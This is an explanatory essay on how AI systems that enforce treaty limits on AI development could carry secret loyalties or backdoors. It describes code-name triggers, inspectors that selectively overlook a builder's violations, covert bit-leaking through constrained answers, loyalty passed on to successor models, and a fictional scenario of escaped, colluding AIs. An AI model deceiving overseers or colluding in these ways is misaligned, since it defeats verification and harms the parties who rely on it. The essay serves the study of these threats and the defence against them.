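# Secret loyalties and backdoors in AI systems that enforce limits on AI development

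## What is a secret loyalty in an AI system that enforces development limits?

A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests that someone has deliberately instilled in an AI model and not disclosed. Most writing on the subject concerns coups, espionage or sabotaged software. A less studied case arises when states or companies agree to limit AI development and use an AI system to check compliance. One of the parties may well build that system. If that party could secretly bias the system in its own favor, it could keep developing AI beyond the limits while its rivals complied.

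### Development limits and the people who would check them

A development limit is an agreed rule on AI development, such as a cap on training computation (the computation used to produce a model) or a ban on a kind of model. One form is the compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification mechanisms, defines as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The parties can state the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a processing speed.

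A cap on computation still allows AI to advance through better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. For that reason, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, works from a draft treaty that restricts research as well as hardware. Under another proposal, the "hardwired pause", chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead produce chips that can only run existing ones. Two of its proponents, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, have in mind a pause of perhaps ten years.

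AI systems that enforce limits on AI development are still only proposals. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. The AI dialogue they agreed to hold in September 2026 has no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Most of what is known about an AI enforcer's weaknesses therefore comes from AI systems doing other jobs.

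Rivals want a limit verified because anyone who keeps it while others don't is at a disadvantage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether to support a pause, because China might not take one. Companies reason the same way. A firm that holds back for a week gives its competitors a week to release something better. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) says that, as a result, no firm wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer.

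In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, proponents of the hardwired pause concede that nobody may ever detect a small model training on a single computer. But they argue that training a model well past today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to convince the world that all those chips were running inference. On that view, much of verification is finding out what known chips are doing.

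In cryptography, the prover is the party being checked, the verifier is the party that checks it, and a commitment is a fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. In the design of Cankaya and colleagues, taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world compute a fingerprint of everything that passes, and the verifier keeps these fingerprints. Later the verifier picks some at random, and the prover must send the matching files to a sealed facility. An altered file won't match its fingerprint. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random has about a 96% chance of exposing the cheating, however much traffic there is. But this only establishes that the files are authentic. Somebody still has to read them and decide whether they describe permitted work, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that step outside their design.

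### Why the reader might be a machine

A verifier enforcing limits on AI development has a great deal to read. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers can get around nearly any limit on AI research inputs by doing the forbidden work on computation that nobody effectively monitors. It follows that the verifier has to account for innocent work too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose logging the chip type, chip-hours and user or owner for every job a company runs, plus the code and datasets for research jobs. Someone must then sort the jobs into work that advances AI capabilities and work that does not. Dean and Larsen would split the sorting between AI classifiers and people, and they admit that the line is hard to draw clearly. They suggest a new disclosure every two weeks.

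Human inspectors can do some of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today but hard to scale, because inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors from a rival country would also see training code and datasets, which are trade secrets at the least, just by doing their job.

An AI reviewer helps with both problems. Scher describes a system that screens all production and research code at high-risk organisations and outputs only its compliance findings, so no human inspector sees the proprietary details. For this to work, Scher says the AI must meet three conditions: it must be competent, resist inputs crafted to make it abandon its instructions, and not be trying to sabotage verification itself. A secretly loyal reviewer fails the last condition. The secrecy that makes an AI reviewer attractive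 also makes this failure harder to detect, because the other party sees the reviewer's findings but not the evidence behind them.

### States A and B

An enforcer is an AI system that monitors compliance with development limits, reports violations or acts on them. An inspector is an enforcer that only reads evidence and returns a finding. The builder is the company or state that trained the enforcer, and the principal is the actor whose interests a secretly loyal model advances.

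Suppose that two states, A and B, agree that no training run may use more than a fixed amount of computation. Data-centre operators in both countries record every job and submit cryptographic commitments to the records. An AI system acts as the inspector. It reads the records inside a sealed facility and returns one of three findings on each job: compliant, violation, or more records needed. Both governments receive only the findings. A built the inspector, perhaps because A has the stronger AI industry, and B agreed to its use.

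B can recognise a false accusation because it knows what is in its own records, though it may struggle to prove its innocence without opening its files. But it must rely on the inspector's findings about A. A could train a model at three times the cap, the inspector could pass the run, and B would see nothing unusual.

In this example, A is both the builder and the principal, but these can be different parties. A third state could have secured the inspector's loyalty by tampering with A's training data, without A or B knowing.

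### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, which other programmers can read to see what the software will do. A large AI model instead consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which determine what it does but can't be read this way. Training starts with more or less random weights. It gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then do further rounds of training on smaller, more selected data, called post-training, to shape the model into an assistant, a coder or an inspector.

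If A's inspector tends to go easy on A, it contains no line that reads "go easy on A". The tendency came from the training examples and is stored somewhere among the same numbers that encode grammar and arithmetic. Security tools can flag a modification to ordinary software's code, but poisoned training examples can bias a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished system (Banerjee and Aarne, *AI Integrity*, 2026).

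B can then examine the inspector itself in two ways. A black-box audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. A white-box audit examines the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs.

### How widely it activates, how freely it acts

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They classify secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines in advance to the model continuously assessing its situation. Action-space breadth ranges from one fixed action to any action the model chooses using its own judgement.

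At the narrow end of both lies the ordinary backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, the trigger being the input or circumstance that switches the behaviour on. A's inspector might return "compliant" on any record that contains a certain project code name, and behave impeccably otherwise. Such an inspector needs no notion of who A is or what the treaty is for. A simply puts the code name in the records of the runs it wants to hide. (B could do the same, if it ever learned the name.)

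In the most sophisticated form of secret loyalty, an AI inspector assesses for every record whether some finding would benefit A, the party it secretly serves, and whether A could get away with it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* lists the abilities this takes: the model must represent its principal and the principal's interests, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection, and choose an action that suits the case. Such an inspector might pass A's oversized training run when the records are unclear enough that a human reviewer could have passed it too, but report the run when the violation is obvious. It might also ask A's rival, B, for more records when a delay would hurt B. Because this behaviour doesn't depend on a fixed trigger such as a code name, detection methods that look for a shortcut from trigger to behaviour may find nothing.

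In one of the other two cases, an inspector could be honest for years until an agreed signal appeared in the records, and from then on use its own judgement to help A. In the other, it could always be disloyal in one fixed way, for example by counting A's computation a few per cent low in every record.

The second dimension is somewhat unusual for an inspector that can return only three findings, because it has little room for invention beyond choosing which records to misjudge. It also receives the party's name and the stakes with every file, or can often infer them, while a general-purpose assistant would have to work out for itself that an opportunity had arisen. A free-ranging loyalty is therefore probably easier for an inspector to carry out than for an AI agent with broad access to a company's computers. This is an inference from the nature of the task, and no experiment on treaty inspectors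 supports it.

Banerjee and Aarne rank subverted models by sophistication, from systematic ideological bias, through basic backdoors, to what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for an attacker across diverse situations without needing a trigger. They add that the tampering may be technically the same at each level and that the difference lies in how capable the model is. Kwon and colleagues use "secret loyalty" more broadly, to include the crude kind that needs a trigger. The broader usage fits an enforcer better, because A may need only a code name that gets one forbidden run past the inspector.

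Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness, intelligence and agency needed for the most sophisticated secret loyalties, but expected that this might change in the near future. Part of that judgement is already out of date. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, could tell around half the time that it was being tested. This ability would help a model hide a secret loyalty, but it is not evidence that Astra has one. Researchers have already built cruder secret loyalties into model organisms, which are models deliberately given a hidden trait so that detection methods can be tested on them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first model organisms for secret loyalty.

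When an AI enforces a treaty, its developer may be the one who plants a secret loyalty, but the literature assumes that the developer is among those deceived. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines a secretly loyal AI as one that conceals its loyalty from legitimate actors "including the AI developer", and Banerjee and Aarne's defences accordingly start with the developer securing its own infrastructure. In the case of A and B, A's excellent computer security would keep third states out of the inspector's training, but it would not protect B from a loyalty that A itself had planted.

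### Favouritism, bias, error and accident

Several other things could make A's inspector favour A, and some of them are public. For example, if the treaty text instructs the inspector to skip A's military data centres, B can read that clause, bargain over it or refuse to sign. Kwon and colleagues make the same point about directives in a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. They say governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with loyalties that are written down, but secret ones need technical solutions.

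Political bias favours a set of views, while a loyalty follows an actor's interests. An inspector trained mostly on A's newspapers might treat every explanation from B's laboratories with suspicion, and would continue to do so even if A came to want B cleared. An inspector loyal to A would then change its findings. Banerjee and Aarne think ideological bias is the least worrying form of subversion, because it shows consistently and evaluators can reveal it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. This is less reassuring for an inspector, because it works on computing records and its bias would show in borderline verdicts, if anywhere.

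An automated inspector can also make plain errors. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that it can label a violator compliant only because nobody gave it the facts that show otherwise. Out-of-date information can produce mistakes in either direction. These errors don't come from favouring a party, but they can still fall unevenly, for instance if A keeps worse records than B. A raw count of each party's missed violations is therefore weak evidence of a secret loyalty. A matched control, which is a test case identical to another except for the party it concerns, gives better evidence. B gives the inspector the same training record twice, once as the work of a laboratory in A and once as its own. If the finding changes with the name over repeated trials, missing facts cannot explain the difference.

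Even when a finding has been changed, it may be unclear whether anyone intended the change. Models acquire goals and habits in training that nobody chose, and these could include an attachment to a particular person or country. Kwon and colleagues point to a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, the individual was Elon Musk, and the developer, xAI, described the behaviour as unintended. By the definition above, an accident like this is not a secret loyalty. But it does the same damage to B, and if A were caught planting a secret loyalty, A would certainly call it an accident.

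A planted loyalty is in one way easier to audit for than a goal that arises by accident, because it serves somebody, and only a limited number of actors have the motive and the means to plant one. An accidental goal could be almost anything, so an auditor hardly knows what to test for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are around 25 high-priority principals for a frontier model. For the inspector that A built, B's list would be shorter, consisting of A, A's allies, and any third state that might have had access to the training data.

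## Which enforcement tasks might AI do, and what could a disloyal system do in each?

How much A's inspector could do for A depends on which jobs the treaty gives it. Much of the work of checking a development limit is exact and needs no AI. A disloyal system's opportunities to help A would be in the steps that take judgement, which are easiest to find by following one piece of evidence from a data centre to a verdict.

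### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a route for two rival states that trust none of each other's chips. The design, published in 2026 as a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Capture works much as in the cable-tap design of Cankaya and colleagues, but the draft also covers reading the files, which that design leaves out.

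Suppose a user sends a question to a model running in one of A's data centres. The question and the reply travel over the same monitored cable. The tap on that cable fingerprints the traffic one small group of data packets at a time. It can't tell the reply from a file download, and it runs fixed circuits rather than software, which leaves an attacker very little to subvert. The fingerprints leave over an optical fibre, and a splitter sends the same signal to A and B. A recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else. A also keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what A claims each stretch of fingerprints represents.

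When B later challenges some of these commitments, A must bring the matching data to an isolated group of computers inside its own facility. The group has at least three computers, of which A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each computer puts the file back together, checks it against the fingerprint, and reruns the computation that A says produced it. Each then checks whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the output served a forbidden purpose. The computers must agree before any result leaves. If every check passes, B may receive only the fingerprints it asked about. If not, the result can identify the suspicious data by its fingerprints.

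The process can also stop early. If A's data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, A fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, A may have lied about the job, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation involves, calling this partly a political question, so the design doesn't cover how to respond to a violation.

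Fingerprinting, random sampling and matching a model against an approved list are exact operations that ordinary software can do. Cankaya names two decisions that aren't: whether to put a new model on the list, and whether a model's outputs are evidence of a forbidden use. The same is true of sorting research code into permitted and forbidden work, and of working out whether a failed check was cheating or a malfunction. The draft doesn't prescribe what software should make these decisions, but it projects that millions of workloads will be screened every day and recommends eliminating manual inspection where possible, which points towards AI inspectors.

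A treaty that only capped total computation would need less of this judgement. Cankaya argues that computation totals are not enough to check compliance with other rules governments might want, such as a requirement that models reason in a form people can read. A treaty that tries to control more will therefore depend more on its inspector.

The three computers can expose a tampered machine, because its result will differ from the others. But if all three run the same inspector model, a loyalty in its weights will produce the same false finding on each. Each party could bring its own model, but honest models will disagree on some borderline files, and every disagreement blocks the result and starts an investigation.

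### Prototypes and proposals

Hausenloy and Li have built an inspector for one of these judgements. According to Cankaya, it consists of Anthropic's Claude model and supporting software. It reads a record of activity and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict. In a demonstration, it used telemetry (the chips' readings of their own power draw, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature) to classify jobs as training or inference and by model size.

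Telemetry shows how a job runs but very little about what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, notes that a model answering questions about sport will look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. The report also says it is unclear how much chip activity differs between workloads, and the method depends on that difference. If the signatures overlap, a disloyal inspector could call A's training run inference and cite real signals in support.

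*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a language model agent to audit the prover's files directly. The agent runs inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that hardware seals off from the machine's owner. The verifier sends it true-or-false questions about the files. The agent can open and search the files, but a filter lets it return only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. It also writes a full account of its reasoning, which it encrypts so that only the prover can read it.

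This arrangement protects the prover's trade secrets, but it's a poor one if the prover also built the auditor. When B asks about A's files, only A has the record of how the auditor reached its answer.

Rowstron tested a prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and emulated secure hardware. Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented its paper and whether it produced the paper's results. The system mostly answered yes, and its five unexpected answers seemed correct when a person checked them. When Rowstron replaced each paper with a random one of the others, the system answered no every time. The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was production quality, so swapping the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks these were the borderline ones.

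A dishonest auditor is harder to detect when an honest one's answers vary this much on questions of judgment. If A's inspector tilted a few borderline answers towards A, the bias would look to B much like ordinary variation.

The prover can also attack an honest auditor by planting instructions in the files it will read. Rowstron concedes that the design can't keep such text out, and relies instead on preserving the evidence. Every file the auditor reads becomes part of a record that both sides sign. This is some deterrent against planted instructions, because anyone who reads them later will recognise them. It does much less against a backdoor, because the trigger can look innocent in the record, as a project code name would.

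The enclave relies on confidential computing, which also requires trust in whoever designs and makes the chip, according to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026*. The report adds that current versions are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes building the limit into the AI agents that states themselves use. Such an agent would generally follow its state's instructions but refuse any action that breached a designated treaty. If agents like these ran A's research, they would refuse to start a training run that exceeded the limit, and B might need to inspect less of A's work. The article proposes this partly to avoid intrusive monitoring, which could make AI agreements hard to accept.

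B would still have to be sure that the refusals are real. An agent with a backdoor could refuse every forbidden run in tests but start one when a particular code name appeared. A might not need a backdoor if it trained its agents to interpret every unclear clause in A's favor. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses having the agents apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the default rules for interpreting treaties. But lawyers disagree about how those rules apply to particular texts, so A could defend a convenient interpretation as an honest one.

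### The disloyal acts, task by task

Some of these tasks appear in working prototypes, and others are only plausible extensions. For each task, suppose the system is secretly loyal to A.

| Task | What the system could do for A | What B would see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which records to challenge | Steer the sample away from A's forbidden runs | A normal-looking sample |
| Classifying a job from telemetry | Call A's training run inference | "Compliant" |
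| Reading code, data or outputs | Pass forbidden research by A or its ally; leak B's methods | One-word answers |
| Approving new models | Clear A's models and find fault with B's | Approvals and refusals, perhaps with reasons |
| Explaining a failed check | Put A's failures down to malfunction and B's to cheating | More investigations of B than of A |
| Halting computation | Stop B's data centres and leave A's running | Its own chips going idle |
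| Helping to train the next inspector | Hand on its loyalty | A new model that passes the agreed tests |

Choosing which records to check is the easiest task to protect, because B can draw its sample at random without an AI. B may be tempted to use one anyway, because A's manifest lets B aim its challenges at particular kinds of file.

Overlooking a violation is the safest thing for a disloyal inspector to do, because no honest party holds the evidence. If a treaty has ten members and the inspector shields both A, the member it secretly serves, and A's ally C, the other eight can pool everything they know and still find no contradiction. Shielding C could help A as much as shielding A itself, if C trains the forbidden model and shares it. The number of violations that could be missed this way depends on how often the inspector lies.

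To catch this, B needs evidence that doesn't pass through the inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends several independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes. It argues that these programmes could work even if a violator split its training across many fairly small clusters, because an extremely scattered network would probably involve many accomplices. An employee in C who reports a hidden training run also reveals that the inspector missed it, though one miss could be an honest mistake.

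Interpreting ambiguous evidence to B's disadvantage is riskier because B can recognise a false accusation, but B may not be able to prove that the inspector is disloyal rather than careless. A fingerprint might fail to match because of an evasion attempt, software that misjudged an unusual case, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The system deters less if a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation. An inspector loyal to A could help A a lot by choosing which anomalies to treat as suspicious, without fabricating any evidence.

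Suppose A and B each have 200 failed checks in a year, all innocent. A fair inspector might flag one in ten as suspicious, so 20 for each state. A disloyal one could flag 10 of A's and 30 of B's. The total is still 40, so the overall false alarm rate matches what the parties would have measured before relying on the system. B will notice that it gets three times as many flags as A, and A will reply that B should maintain its equipment better.

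Those flags also expose some of B's secrets. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure for suspicious cases, ending in a finding of either error or malice. This is sensible if the inspector is honest, but if it isn't, each false suspicion opens more of B's files, and A can learn about B's research through the official procedure.

An inspector could also leak secrets through its findings. Rowstron limits this by allowing about 40 questions per session, each with four possible answers. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session can reveal at most about 80 bits. The limit works well against a verifier that tries to reconstruct the prover's data question by question, since the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. But Rowstron assumes an auditor that both sides trust. An auditor secretly loyal to the verifier could use the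 four answers as a code. It could send a 256-bit cryptographic key in 128 answers, which fit into four sessions, although the answers would make no sense as responses to the questions.

The code would be much harder to spot for shorter secrets. Whether B is about to start a large training run is one bit, and the inspector can convey it by answering "unsure" where it would otherwise have answered "true". This may be why Cankaya is stricter, warning that leaking even a single-digit number of bits from the evaluation computers could be consequential. I think the difference comes from what the prover is protecting, since 80 bits would reveal almost nothing about a model's weights but could reveal a lot about a plan.

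Secrets can also leak more directly. In Rowstron's tests, the model ran outside the enclave, on its provider's servers, so the provider received whatever the auditor read. If the provider is a company in A, A could learn what is in B's files without any code.

All of this assumes that a single inspector, built by A, serves both states. Arms control between two states has usually worked differently. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* classified 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty inspects in 26%, and an outside organisation in 21%.

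If A and B followed the two-party pattern, B's inspector would read A's files and A's inspector would read B's. B has no reason to build an inspector that overlooks A's violations. But B's inspector might report false violations or send A's secrets to B, so A would want strong assurances before letting it in. Mutual inspection therefore removes the disloyal act that is hardest to notice, which is overlooking violations, and leaves false reports and theft, which the victim has some chance of noticing. It also requires each state to let a rival's AI read its most valuable code.

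An international body could run the inspector instead. Uppsala University (2026) found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities of the network that detects nuclear tests. Uppsala University's researchers propose a similar approach for AI, with continuous monitoring of computation first and site visits as a backstop. However, continuous monitoring produces a lot of data, and an international body that wants an AI to read it will probably have to get the model from one of the few countries that can build one.

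### Reporting a violation and stopping one

An inspector's findings do harm only when somebody acts on them. If A's inspector falsely accuses B, B can protest, offer more records or ask for another review before anything happens to its data centres. If an enforcer can halt computation itself, B can't do any of this before the shutdown. If it stops a cluster of 100,000 chips for two weeks while the parties argue, B loses about 34 million chip-hours, even if everyone eventually agrees that the alarm was false. A disloyal enforcer could also choose when to act, such as in the last days of a permitted training run or during a military crisis in which B's government relies on those data centres.

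Either kind of system can spare A by failing to act, whether that means not reporting a violation or not halting a cluster. In both cases, B sees nothing happen.

Anthropic's tool Clio analyses how customers use Claude and passes only high-level summaries to people. It catches coordinated misuse, but Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately doesn't connect its outputs to automatic enforcement. A treaty has an additional reason to avoid automatic enforcement. Even an honest enforcer will raise false alarms, and an automatic halt comes close to treating every bug as a deliberate violation.

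Treaty-following agents stop forbidden work only by the state that uses them. Using them is fairly safe for B as long as B builds its own. If B relied on agents from A, they could refuse to do permitted research and cite the treaty as the reason. B would at least know about each refusal and could check it against the treaty's text.

### Consensus-1

The most detailed account of a disloyal enforcer is fictional. A 2026 scenario that branches off from AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's story about the arrival of superhuman AI, ends with an AI called Consensus-1 enforcing an arms-control treaty. Three AI systems design Consensus-1. Elara-3 serves the United States. Deep-2 has gained control over much of China's military technology, and Agent-4 has escaped from an American company. Deep-2 and Agent-4 both pursue their own goals, whatever they tell their host governments.

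The three AIs offer the humans a treaty that restricts AI development. In private, they have also agreed to divide outer space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. They build Consensus-1 to uphold both agreements. Nobody outside the highest levels of the US government hears about the private one.

Consensus-1 is a hypothetical AI that keeps the peace between states and referees AI development under a treaty. It is useful as a thought experiment, but it isn't evidence that a disloyal enforcer is likely. Its hidden loyalty concerns the division of space, which the public treaty doesn't mention and which won't matter for years. China could have checked every verdict on every data centre and found nothing wrong. Tests that compare how an enforcer treats two states' records would miss this kind of loyalty.

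China also has its own AI, Deep-2, in the negotiations, but this doesn't help because Deep-2 is part of the bargain. Suspicion between two rivals can keep a jointly designed enforcer neutral only if the designers on each side really work for that side. In the scenario, manufacturers also produce new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and by the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI hardware. Anyone who came to distrust it would have to replace the chips as well as the model.

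### Training the replacement

An AI treaty inspector would go out of date as the systems it inspects improve. The parties might well ask it to help train its replacement by writing practice cases or grading trial verdicts, since it would have seen more treaty records than any person. If it were secretly loyal to one party, A, it could grade verdicts that favour A slightly higher, which could pass the bias on to the new inspector. Experts from the other party, B, could supervise the training, confirm that no engineer from A had touched the data, and still miss the bias.

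Cankaya's design partly remedies this, because the parties can screen old records again with newer software as long as the fingerprints and the data behind them remain in storage. A cheat has to guess what future software will detect, and if an inspector passed A's forbidden run this year, its successor may discover that. This works best if the successor comes from a different builder and was trained on different examples. If the old inspector trained its successor, the new one may pass the same files again.

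## How much cheating could a disloyal inspector hide, and would a builder take the risk?

Planting a secret loyalty makes sense only if the inspector overlooks enough of A's violations to make cheating worth the risk. Hiding that many is difficult because B checks a random sample and needs to find only one overlooked violation.

### The odds of one hit

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of A's records shows a violation, perhaps because A has split a forbidden training run into many small jobs and labelled them as permitted work. B draws 5,000 records at random, and the inspector reads them. Call the violating share f, the sample size n, and the probability that the inspector recognises a violating record s. Any record drawn has a probability fs of being a violation that the inspector recognises. The inspector therefore lets one record through with probability 1 − fs, and all n with probability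 (1 − fs)^n. The chance of at least one detection is:

1 − (1 − fs)^n

If a fraction f = 0.001 of A's records are violations and the inspector checks n = 5,000 of them, an honest inspector that recognises 90% of violations has about a 99% chance of catching at least one. If the inspector recognises only 5% of A's violations, the chance drops to about 22%. It can still recognise 90% of B's violations, so B would notice nothing wrong from how it inspects B's own records.

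Cankaya's sampling table assumes that every check finds a flaw if there is one. If the inspector finds only one flaw in twenty, 3,000 clean checks show with 95% confidence that the violating share is below 2%, rather than below 0.1%.

Whether A cheats also depends on the stakes. Suppose the chance of detection is p, and A gains G if nobody detects the violation and loses C if somebody does. A's average result from cheating is then (1 − p)G − pC, which is positive when p is below G/(G + C). Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, derive a more general condition for cryptographic protocols that also includes a payoff for honest behaviour.

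If A would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, the threshold is a 25% chance of detection. The table shows what happens to A as the inspector becomes more disloyal, with everything else held fixed.

| Share of A's violations the inspector recognises | Chance of at least one detection | A's average result from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | loses 2.96G |
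| 50% | 92% | loses 2.67G |
| 10% | 39% | loses 0.57G |
| 5% | 22% | gains 0.12G |
| 1% | 5% | gains 0.80G |

An inspector that misses half of A's violations is almost no use to A. With these numbers, cheating is worth the risk for A only if the inspector misses about 94% of them. Planted test violations should expose such a strong bias more easily than a slight one.

The loyalty matters over a wide range of stakes, although the choice of C = 3G is arbitrary and 22% is only just below 25%. Cheating is worth the risk with the honest inspector only if G is about 90 times C or more, but with the inspector that recognises 5% it is worth the risk unless C is more than about 3.5 times G. Anywhere between those limits, the loyalty alone makes cheating worth the risk.

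Nobody knows how large G would be relative to C under a real treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a large enough lead in frontier AI might give a state a durable and decisive advantage. If A expected such an advantage, G could be hundreds of times C, and even the honest inspector would not deter it. States can accept weak detection when G is small. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. They expect states to want much more certainty about AI.

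### What larger samples can and can't fix

The calculation assumes that B samples at random from a large pool, that the inspector judges each record separately, that one detection is enough to prove cheating, and that A cares only about its average result. A secret loyalty could easily make the second assumption false.

If the inspector decides separately whether to shield each record, B can compensate by checking more of them. Doubling the sample to 10,000 raises the chance of detection from 22% to 39%, and cheating is no longer worth the risk. But the inspector might instead identify the records from A's forbidden run and decide once whether to shield the whole run. If it shields 19 runs in 20, the chance of detection is about 5%, whether B samples 5,000 records or 500,000. If the inspector has a backdoor and A puts the trigger in every record of the run, the chance is zero.

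B also needs to find the violation in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* treats the scheduling of inspections as a game between inspector and inspected party, and uses "critical time" for the longest delay before detection that still meets an agreement's objectives. If A's forbidden run has to survive two separate audits, each with a 22% chance of detection, the total chance of detection is again 39%. But if A can finish training and copy the model between audits, a later detection may come too late to matter. Daley makes the same point about treaties in general, arguing that detection after the model has been trained and copied still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

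Some evidence needs much less judgement to interpret. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter mounted outside the chips can detect the regular rhythm of training in jobs declared as inference. The best disguise in the study escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and needed 93% more computation to reach the same training result. On those figures, A would usually be caught despite the extra computation. But if an inspector loyal to A interprets the meter's readings, A might not need the disguise.

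### False accusations

Inspectors also flag innocent records, so a single flag doesn't prove that a builder cheated. Suppose B cheats as much as A does, with five real violations among its 5,000 sampled records. An honest inspector finds four or five of them. If it also flags 1% of innocent records, that adds about 50 false accusations, and roughly 92% of its flags are wrong. Even a small error rate has this effect because real violations are so rare.

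Suppose the inspector is loyal to A and raises its false-alarm rate on B's records from 1% to 1.2%. B gets about 60 false accusations instead of 50, and the share of wrong flags rises from 92% to 93%. An investigator who opens the flagged files will find mostly innocent explanations either way, and only innocent ones if B never cheats. Chance alone typically moves the count by about seven from one sample to the next, so ten extra flags are weak evidence of bias. After ten audits, B would have about 600 false flags, compared with 500 from an even-handed inspector. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but by then B has had a hundred extra investigations.

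The parties would probably want to cap the rate of false alarms. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the Cold War as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines this as a model of an inspector checking whether another party keeps an obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises a version in which the inspector first considers only tests that meet a fixed false-alarm probability, then works out which probability is best.

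A cap on false positives gives the inspected party something to exploit. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) works through a case in which inspectors must keep false positives below 5%. The host country can choose an arrangement that forces the inspectors to set their alarm threshold as high as possible, which makes a real diversion of nuclear material harder to detect. The study therefore requires a detection probability that holds whatever the host does. Under an AI treaty, A could similarly try to make its permitted work look suspicious, which would push the parties to make the inspector more lenient. A would have an advantage because it trained the inspector and could learn in private which innocent features set it off.

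Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft argued that cheating can also succeed when it is sampled, if there are so many false alarms that verifiers learn to dismiss anomalies. If verifiers follow up only one flag in ten, even the honest inspector's chance of catching A falls from 99% to about 36%. An inspector loyal to A could help cause this by being too strict with everyone, including A, which would look like the opposite of favouritism.

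### The builder's own risk

So far the only risk to A has been that somebody detects its violation. A also risks somebody discovering that it rigged the inspector.

Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe an adversary that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. They think this fits many business, political and diplomatic settings, where a cheat can't tolerate the embarrassment and loss of reputation of being caught. A protocol against such an adversary can allow some cheating to succeed, as long as it catches each attempt with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. They add that some adversaries will accept a considerable risk of being caught, so the designers have to choose a high enough factor for each case.

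Cankaya bases a treaty system on the argument that a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, while an openly hostile one can try as often as it likes. The party checking for cheating can therefore add imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

The argument has some force against a builder. If the world learned that A had rigged the inspector, all its past verdicts would be in doubt, and governments that use A's other models would start to question those too. Suppose A would lose 50 times as much from exposure as it would gain from one successful violation. By the same formula, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. A planted loyalty could also be discovered at any time while the inspector is in service. If the chance of discovery is 1% each year, it is nearly 10% over ten years.

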